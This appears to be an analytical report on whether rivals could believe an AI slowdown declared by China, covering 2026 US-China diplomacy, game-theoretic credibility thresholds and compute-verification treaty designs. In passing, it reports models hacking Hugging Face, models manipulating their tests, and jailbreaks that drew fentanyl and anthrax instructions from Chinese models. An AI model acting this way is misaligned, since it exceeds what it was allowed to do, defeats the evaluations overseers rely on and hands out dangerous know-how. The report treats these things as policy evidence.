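# Whether foreign rivals could believe an AI slowdown declared by a closed state

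## What is being asked, and where US-China diplomacy stands

An AI pause, or slowdown, is a declared stop to, or limit on, frontier AI development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building stronger ones. Rules on how people use finished models are a separate subject. A pause in one country does little good if its competitors think it is a trick and speed up. A promise to pause is hardest to believe when it comes from a closed state (or "opaque state"), where no free press, independent courts or opposition can check the government's actions from within, and foreign access is limited. China is the main case today, and the Soviet Union is the main historical one.

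As of early December 2026, neither China nor the United States has declared a pause. This report is therefore about a commitment Beijing might make someday, whose credibility Washington and others would then have to judge.

States are closed to different degrees, and the more closed a state is, the harder it is for anyone inside it to contradict the government publicly. If an American president announced that the country's AI companies had stopped training larger models, a reporter could look for an engineer who knew otherwise, a shareholder could sue, and a committee of Congress could call the chief executives to testify. A false announcement might still go unexposed (the United States hid the Manhattan Project from its own public for years), but the president would be taking a risk. Political scientists use the term audience cost for the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly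 breaking a promise or backing down from a threat. In a closed state that damage may be small, or it may be real but invisible from abroad, and in both cases a foreign government cannot rely on it much.

A promise is credible when a rival has good reason to believe it, given what the promiser would gain by breaking it. Credibility also depends on exactly what the state promises, and even the American companies that favor slowing down have not agreed on what that should be. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a question-and-answer piece for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes several options. A limit could apply to what models are able to do, to how developers allocate compute (the processing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers, used to train and run AI models), or to how they split their resources between running current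 models and developing new ones. These limits differ a lot in how an outsider could check them. Chips sit in buildings that draw electricity, but somebody has to test a model to know its abilities, and the split of resources shows up mainly in a company's own records. A promise to "slow down" with no quantity attached would be worse than any of these, because no rival could tell when the state had broken it.

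### Intent, compliance and durability

"Can we believe them?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the leaders meant to slow AI development when they announced it, whether the country is doing so now, and whether it will continue.

Leaders may sincerely declare a slowdown while a ministry, a company or an army laboratory carries on. In China this worry is tied to military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. A state could also comply without being sincere. If it were short of chips, it might announce as policy a slowdown it could not have avoided, keep to it, and start again when the chips arrived. An inspector who visited in the meantime would find nothing wrong. A government that meant its promise and kept it for two years could still drop it after a change of leader or a war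 scare.

Different evidence bears on each question. The announcement itself gives a listener almost no evidence of intent because it is cheap talk, a statement that an honest state and a cheating state can make with equal ease. A costly signal is stronger evidence because it is an act whose burden an honest state can bear but a cheating state would find too great.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is complying with a commitment. Some of that evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching another from outside, such as satellites, seismometers and intercepted signals. Some comes from on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors examine a place in person. Both methods have persistent trouble with undeclared sites, which are facilities that an agreement covers but that the state has kept off the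 list it gave the other side.

No inspection today can show whether a slowdown will last. The concern is breakout, in which a state resumes forbidden work, openly or secretly, to gain a lead before others can respond. That risk depends on how much a lead would be worth later, how soon the others would notice, and what they could still do about it.

A rival does not need a good answer on intent if the answers to the other two questions are good enough. A government that wants to cheat, but could not do so without others seeing it in time, is about as safe a partner as a sincere one. This helps because intent is what outsiders are worst placed to judge.

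### How much belief is enough

A small game shows why belief matters and how confident a rival must be. Suppose China has announced a pause and the United States must decide whether to hold back too. The table gives the payoffs to the United States, the rival in this example. The numbers are invented, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter.

| | The pause is real | The pause is a sham |
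|---|---|---|
| Rival restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Rival races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the rival's best outcome, worth 4, assuming it fears the technology enough to prefer that nobody rushes. Racing while the other side holds back is worth 3 to the rival, both sides racing is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0.

Let p be the probability, in the rival's judgment, that the pause is real. Restraint then earns 4p on average, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p). The rival should restrain itself only if

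4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 2/3. At even odds, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the rival races, even though mutual restraint is the outcome it would like best. At p = 0.8 restraint is worth 3.2 against 2.8, and the answer flips. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, everyone restrained and everyone racing, and what each side believes about the other decides between them. China would face the same table with the roles reversed.

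The two-thirds threshold comes from comparing restraint with racing. If the other side cheats, the rival scores 2 points less by holding back than by racing (2 minus 0). If the other side is honest, it scores 1 point more (4 minus 3). The threshold is the potential loss divided by the sum of the potential loss and gain, or 2/(2 + 1), so it changes with the payoffs. If the rival would discover a sham early enough to restart and make up some of the lost ground, the 0 might become a 1, and the threshold would fall to one half. If the rival believed that falling behind meant permanent subordination, and the 0 became −6, it would need to be almost 90% sure that the other side was honest.

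Suppose a rival starts out thinking there is a one-in-five chance that the pause is real. To become two-thirds confident, it needs evidence that is eight times as likely to come from an honest state as from a cheating one. A bare announcement doesn't help, since both kinds of state would make it. If inspectors never falsely accuse an honest state, a clean report is enough only if they had at least a seven-in-eight chance of catching a cheating one. For a rival that started at even odds, a one-in-two chance would be enough. Two reasonable governments could therefore read the same clean report and act differently only because one was more suspicious to begin with.

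All this assumes that the rival ranks mutual restraint above racing alone. If the 3 in the table were a 5, the condition would become 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2, which no probability can satisfy. Even a rival that was certain of the pause would race, because racing alone would be worth 5 to it and mutual restraint only 4. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which no amount of inspecting the other side could fix unless the payoffs changed.

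Repeating the game can change those payoffs. If the state that paused would discover the rival's racing and resume racing itself, the rival would get 5 for one round and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. Restraint is then the better choice for the rival as long as it values each round at least one third as much as the round before. This works only if there is a next round, so it will not reassure someone who expects a single lead in AI to be decisive.

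Some apparent disputes about Chinese honesty are therefore about payoffs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports President Trump's stated view that coming out ahead of China is what counts most in AI. Better evidence from Beijing would not sway a government that held this view without reservation, because it would be playing the second game. The quality of that evidence could be decisive for a government that feared the technology itself, since it would be playing the first.

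### The calls for a slowdown

The question became practical during 2026. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. The signatories wanted "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not a halt. Automated development is the use of AI systems to build their successors. Singer considered verification tools essential because they let companies show that they are doing what they claim, in a market and a world short of trust. He also called the science of verification "nascent" and said it was not yet clear what is technically possible.

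On the weekend of September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and leaders of several other AI companies called for slower development. Their reasoning, as Leicht described it, was that AI systems were helping researchers build better ones faster and faster, while safety measures kept failing and internal incidents piled up. Amodei suggested checking compliance through embedded evaluators, independent outsiders who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models, logs and internal communications to assess its safety practices and investigate incidents. Leicht thought this the most obvious mechanism, but noted that the industry would first need to agree on what counts as "paced" development. The government would then have to endorse the result, write it into law and eventually take it to other countries. Neither Washington nor Beijing was receptive.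 Trump had indicated that he was not interested, and China's Foreign Ministry spoke of fearmongering.

Amodei's November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", outlines legislation that would combine outside testing and evaluators inside the labs with government power to block risky training. It would also include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

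These proposals are for American companies under American law, where courts and reporters already do part of the checking. They leave open what would happen in other countries. In September, Singer asked whether China would gain ground while American companies slowed or would face similar trade-offs over safety. Embedding evaluators is also a much bigger request when the lab is in Beijing or Hangzhou and the evaluators are foreigners reading its internal messages.

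### The September summit in Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The formal arrangements on AI came out of the September meeting, a state visit from September 23 to 25. They had precedents under President Biden. Officials from the two countries held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

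Shortly before the summit, US-China trade talks included the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said on September 24 (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). At the summit, the leaders made the dialogue a standing arrangement for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. Separately, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Associated Press judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the smaller steps important (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

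The two governments published slightly different versions of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story on the site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said "in November 2026". According to Berkowitz, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text does not use it. These differences don't matter in an agreement to talk, but if an agreement limited something, a mismatch over what the central term covers would give a cheating state an excuse.

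The incident channel has been compared to the Cold War "red telephone". It may well help in an emergency, but it gives a rival hardly any evidence about a slowdown, because it carries only what the sender chooses to send. It was also unfinished. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents it would be used for. On November 17, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

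### Shenzhen, and the missing November session

In a speech in New York on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), another account of the speech, adds that the arrangement involves no commitment to slow AI development. Shared testing methods could be useful groundwork for a later agreement, since two governments that measure a model's abilities in the same way can at least discuss the same results, but the methods provide no information about models that a lab has not disclosed.

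Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

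Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters at the White House that they would work out joint guardrails, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). These remarks describe an intention to write rules whose content is still to be decided.

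Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. On November 10 Bessent said only that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and a week later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. No report of a separate session has turned up since, in English or Chinese, nor has any document or decision from one. That is weak evidence that officials did not meet, because the September round took place inside trade talks and the Commerce Ministry disclosed it in a briefing on those talks. A November round could have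 happened just as quietly. The leaders' conversation about AI in Shenzhen may also have taken the place of a separate session.

The pledge on military decisions is the closest thing to a mutual commitment on AI to come out of the 2026 meetings, but it covers only the use of AI, so both countries could honor it while building stronger models as fast as they can. It would also be hard for either country to know whether to believe the other, because a foreign government has no obvious way to tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and Bessent mentioned no means of checking. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

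## The case that the pause could not be believed

Suppose Beijing went beyond talks and announced a pause. Skeptics think Washington should give the announcement no weight. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has four steps:

1. In an open society, journalists, courts, legislators, investors and departing employees expose broken promises. A closed state can silence all of them.
2. A government that can halt every lab in the country by order can also restart one by order, and keep that order secret.
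3. A state that carries on while its rivals hold back might gain an enormous advantage.
4. The announcement is therefore cheap talk, and a cautious rival has to plan as if it were false.

Few prominent opponents of a pause make the whole argument. Most say that China would never agree to one or that the United States must stay ahead, and neither claim is about whether anyone could check a Chinese promise.

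### What the opponents have said

Treasury Secretary Bessent made the bluntest statement on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). He was predicting that China would refuse, and did not say how he would view a Chinese agreement to pause. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wants the two governments to discuss pacing, saw two possibilities. Chinese cooperation might change the American position, or nothing China did would change it. Bessent's later remarks fit both. Eight days after ruling out a pause, he said the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. In his November speech, he warned that the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about their differences,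 according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* (2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium on competitive grounds. On September 13 he urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Yet in the same conversation he expected Trump and Xi to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another", which suggests he saw some value in Chinese commitments. He did reject a transnational AI agency, which could have carried out inspections.

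Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May essay on American and Chinese AI leadership, argues at length that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and it thinks safety talks with Chinese experts would go best from that position. The essay does not discuss verifying a pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This reason applies only if China would refuse to pause or would cheat, since a pause it verifiably kept would not let it build AI first.

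The claim that China would agree to a pause and then cheat is easier to find in informal debate. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the American system is open and the Chinese one closed, and that the cheating might start two, four or ten years in.

### Who would expose a broken promise

Events in 2026 support what the skeptics say about open societies. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that neither it nor OpenAI, another former employer, was "acting responsibly". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) includes a copy of the post that shows 172 million views. The Center for American Progress noted that after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, state attorneys general opened investigations and some members of Congress demanded hearings.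 Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

These checks have worked less well on the government than on companies. The same think tank describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for frontier models that the Trump administration set up in 2026. The public knew within months that the system existed, but in September plaintiffs were still suing to see its text.

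Even so, an outsider can learn something from silence in an open society, because a breach would probably have made noise. Suppose that 2,000 people would know about a secret breach, and that each has a one-in-2,000 chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that the secret survives a year is then

(1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.37.

In a closed state, where each person is perhaps ten times less likely to speak or to find a publisher, the chance that a secret violation stays hidden for a year is about 0.90. Suppose a rival starts out thinking there is a one-in-five chance that the pause is real. After two years without a leak from either country, its confidence in the open state rises to about 65%, just short of the two-thirds it needed in the earlier example, while its confidence in the closed state rises only to 23%.

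In late 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, offered direct evidence that Chinese claims about AI safety diverge from practice. An opinion article in *Nature* had just called China the world leader in AI governance, and a scientist quoted by *Nature* had described DeepSeek as the most regulated AI company in the world. Colville's group asked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max for instructions for making drugs, poisons, explosives and a biological weapon, using jailbreaks, which are phrasings that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

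Both models gave detailed instructions, including for fentanyl and anthrax, after about five minutes of effort. The trick that worked on Qwen had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had long since blocked it, and the company closed the testers' accounts after one attempt. DeepSeek's own technical papers reported that its models were jailbroken up to three times as often as comparable models. DeepSeek said a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but the testers jailbroke the model on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

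Colville did not say how many attempts were made or how many succeeded, so the tests are closer to a demonstration than a measurement. Anthropic cites figures from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these labs, but it did not produce the figures. It also says that an independent assessment in April 2026 found similar weaknesses in a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

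The results are good evidence that strict rules on paper had not produced strict safeguards, but much weaker evidence about a pause. A weak safeguard may come from haste or indifference rather than deceit, and the boast about regulation came from an outside scientist, not from Beijing. The testers could also check that boast from abroad, without any Chinese journalist or court, because the models were public, whereas a lab that broke a pause would keep its new model to itself.

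Colville, drawing on Chinese policy documents, describes an AI safety framework from China's internet regulator that is full of phrases familiar from the international safety community. According to the expert commentary published with it, the framework was meant to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. A government with that motive has a reason to make reassuring statements whether or not it acts on them, though a government that did act on them would want the trust too.

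### Halting and restarting by order

Beijing could stop its labs without winning a vote or surviving a lawsuit, but skeptics argue that the same power makes a Chinese pause easy to undo. If Congress had written a pause into law, a company that restarted early would be breaking that law, and a court could rule that it had. Where the ruling party stands above the courts, it can secretly tell one lab to resume while the public pause stays in force for the others. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in secret after signing the treaty that banned them.

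The order is easy to give, but the lab still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, and a decree does not hide these from foreign satellites or intelligence services.

Beijing's control may also be less complete than this argument assumes. The China Media Project points out that provincial governments flouted environmental rules for the sake of growth in the 1990s and 2000s, and that officials widely ignored basic safety protocols during the zero-Covid policy. The central government has meanwhile set a target of 70% AI penetration into the economy and society within two years. A province under pressure to meet that target might shelter a lab that Beijing sincerely meant to stop.

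A pause could fail because the central government is too strong or because it is too weak, and skeptics sometimes cite both risks without noticing that they call for different remedies. A government with tight control could put the state's full resources behind a secret program, and promises from the labs themselves would be little assurance against that. If control is loose, a lab might defy the pause on its own, but it would have fewer resources, and Beijing would have its own reasons to find and close it. Evidence that provinces disobey Beijing makes a secret state program somewhat less likely, so it shouldn't count as further proof of one.

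The argument about secret orders applies almost as well to a classified program in a democracy. A president might struggle to restart a well-known company's training runs without anyone noticing, but an intelligence agency or military laboratory could continue in secret. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called this the greatest worry about any pause, citing Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Another, who had believed that China would secretly defect, conceded that the American and Chinese governments would both be tempted to.

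If 500 carefully vetted people knew of a classified program, and each had a one-in-5,000 chance per year of exposing it, the secret would survive the year about 90% of the time, the same as for the closed state in the invented example above. A democracy still has some advantages, since a leaker can find a newspaper willing to publish and a new administration may have reasons to expose what the last one did. But these advantages work slowly, so they offer little reassurance to a foreign government deciding whether to hold back this year.

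The skeptics' second step is therefore a good argument against trusting any state's secret laboratories, but a weaker one for distrusting China in particular. In a closed state, however, ordinary commercial labs could also become secret ones with little public trace.

### How much a cheat would gain

A bigger prize makes cheating more tempting, which lowers the chance that the pause is real. It also makes being fooled more harmful, which raises the confidence a rival needs. In the earlier example, a rival that feared permanent subordination had to be almost 90% sure that the pause was real. If it initially put the chance at one in five, it would need evidence 32 times as likely to come from an honest state as from a cheating one. Inspectors who never accused an honest state would have to catch a cheating one at least 31 times in 32, where seven in eight had been enough before.

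American officials do talk as if the prize were this large. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this attitude to the belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI will win outright. Anthropic argues that an early lead can grow because AI models increasingly help to build their successors, and that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". But it also thinks the word "race" is misleading, because there may be no finish line after which one side has won for good.

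In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also count. Bauschard also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the country that built it would still control it. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, so the disagreement is over how much a lead is worth. Nobody has measured that, and the skeptics are much more confident about it than the evidence justifies.

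How much China could gain by cheating also depends on its chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total AI computing output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is roughly right, a secret Chinese program started soon would spend its first years catching up. The Astral Codex Ten readers who expected later cheating argued that China could honor the pause while it built chip factories, then break it once the American lead had shrunk. That is a serious objection to a pause that limits models but not chip production. It is also compatible with China keeping its word in the early years, when another reader thought its incentive to agree would be strongest.

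### From cheap talk to planning for the worst

In their final step, skeptics are right that a bare announcement should not change a rival's estimate of the chance that China is holding back. But that estimate need not be near zero. A rival that already put the chance at 80%, perhaps because chips were scarce, could reasonably hold back too after the announcement. To conclude that the rival should assume the announcement is false, rather than just uninformative, skeptics also need to show that the starting estimate is low, that wrongly trusting China would be catastrophic, or both. The absence of independent newspapers and courts doesn't establish either one.

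Being fooled by a sham pause might also do less harm than skeptics suppose. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. Anthropic agrees that Chinese labs rely heavily on copying. The more they copy, the less ground the United States would lose to a sham Chinese pause, at least until a secret program could advance on its own.

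Most importantly, the argument covers only evidence from inside the closed state, not what foreigners could see for themselves. It shows that words alone are not enough, but rivals could still have other grounds for believing a pause. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer for general readers, josefely (2026) starts from much the same game theory as the skeptics and agrees that a one-sided slowdown fails, then goes through ways of checking a mutual one.

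To reach the stronger conclusion, a skeptic has to argue that the two governments would never accept adequate checks. One Astral Codex Ten reader argued this, suggesting that each side might care more about being free to cheat than about catching the other, and that they might knowingly agree to monitoring too weak to work. The reader put the odds of the US military voluntarily admitting Chinese inspectors at close to zero.

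## The case that verification can replace trust

If the two governments accepted adequate checks, it would matter much less whether either believed the other's announcement. People who hold this view usually grant most of what skeptics say about closed states, including that a Chinese engineer is unlikely to report a violation to a newspaper. They expect a rival to check China's conduct directly instead, because frontier AI needs scarce chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and censorship doesn't reduce those needs.

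An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs 70 megawatts before cooling, whether it is in Guizhou or Texas. The chips are also hard to make in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A closed state can still lock foreigners out of a building and keep its employees quiet, so its political system still matters, but less than it would if employees were the only source of evidence.

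### A complete draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and want the United States and China to lead a halt that could last decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

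The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run uses, and bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered it. Companies could keep running existing models, but could not give any of them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. A new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after the developer had disclosed its code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations.

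Inspectors can check such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making these chips.

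The cutoff of 16 follows from the training limits. At the low numerical precision that Scher and colleagues assume, and with half its capacity in use, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would need about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the banned level. Larger hidden clusters would get there much sooner:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned) |
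|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. The table shows that a 1,000-chip site, which might escape notice, could reach the banned level in 12 days. That run would use only a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, which would give a state little reason to break a treaty. Over a year, however, the same chips could perform about ten times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

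Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work. They could also insist on slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft allows foreigners less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military ones, where an American government would be most suspicious.

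### Limits on research

Counting chips would soon not be enough, because training is becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^22, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 27 days. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that published a report on pacing AI in August 2026, thinks efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same 16 chips would need less than a day.

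The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. It allows applied work, such as medical diagnosis, that does not make models more capable in general. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Members would promise not to punish whistleblowers and would offer asylum to them and their families.

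Physical evidence is much weaker for a ban on research. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), reports that about half the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. The paper lists 28 possible ways to check or support a research ban, some of which are not ready for use. For covert projects, it gives top priority to whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, followed closely by interviews. A closed state is best at preventing whistleblowing and candid interviews, so the skeptics' argument applies almost unchanged to a research ban.

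Scher argues that researchers would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, while calling the figure speculative. Those penalties would help deter companies and lone academics, but a secret state program would not have to fear its own government's prosecutors.

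### What happens on suspicion

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would run the monitoring and pass what it learned to both governments unfiltered. Each government would also keep gathering its own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the technical body's judgment.

If American analysts suspected an undeclared data center in Sichuan and Washington complained, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If Washington wasn't satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agreed, China would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

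The weak point is that the Council must agree to an inspection by consensus, which would let China veto one on its own soil. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Scher notes that the convention gives the inspected state no right of refusal. No state has ever used the convention's procedure. A Chinese veto would raise American suspicions without settling them, since an honest government might also refuse an inspection to protect an unrelated military secret.

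Under the draft, a member with credible evidence could act without waiting for the Council, normally starting with sanctions. As a last resort, it could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate action. The Council would review the action afterward. In the hardest cases, then, each government would again rely on its own intelligence. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, which is meant to stop it from signing, building up and then leaving.

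This argument assumes that Beijing would admit American inspectors and Washington would admit Chinese ones. Skeptics doubt this, and they may be right. If either government refused, there would be no pause, but the other would not fall behind by trusting a false declaration, because it need not slow its own AI development until the inspectors arrive.

### The chips nobody has counted

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including this draft. They divide verification into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect known methods to be enough for the first two, since inspectors can cut the power at a monitored site and governments can halt production at a handful of factories. As dangerous training needs fewer chips, finding hidden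 ones is the first task to become unmanageable. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would agree.

If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to find the chips already hidden only once, when the agreement began. Even that would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies, and they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100 chips have already been smuggled into China.

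A cheating state would choose the route least likely to expose it, so excellent monitoring of declared sites cannot make up for a poor search for undeclared ones. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only half of those at hidden ones. A cheating state would use a hidden site, so if a rival had put the chance that the pause was real at one in five, a clean report would raise it only to one in three, short of the two-thirds the rival needed in the earlier example.

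### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a much smaller commitment. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and formerly chaired Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under her pact, the two countries would need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and what their early signs are, not on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. The pact would set no permanent speed limit, but specified development work would slow or stop if those signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up.

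The possible signs Wagman lists include AI systems doing more AI research on their own, models getting better at manipulating their tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in compute use. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the sensible strategy.

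This pact would be easier to sign than the Berkeley draft, since nobody has to stop anything on the first day, but it would probably be harder to check. Of those signs, only a jump in compute leaves much physical trace. The others appear in test results and internal records, which a closed state controls, and someone would still have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up. Wagman recognizes part of the problem, noting that evaluators embedded in companies do not solve it between strategic rivals. But her article does not say who would look for the signs inside a Chinese laboratory, and unless that is settled, the pact depends on China to report them itself.

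### Preparing before there is anything to verify

IFP does not think the evidence yet justifies slowing down, but it wants the United States to have tools ready to verify an agreement in case that changes. It argues that a reliable deal today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Without better tools, an agreement to pace AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

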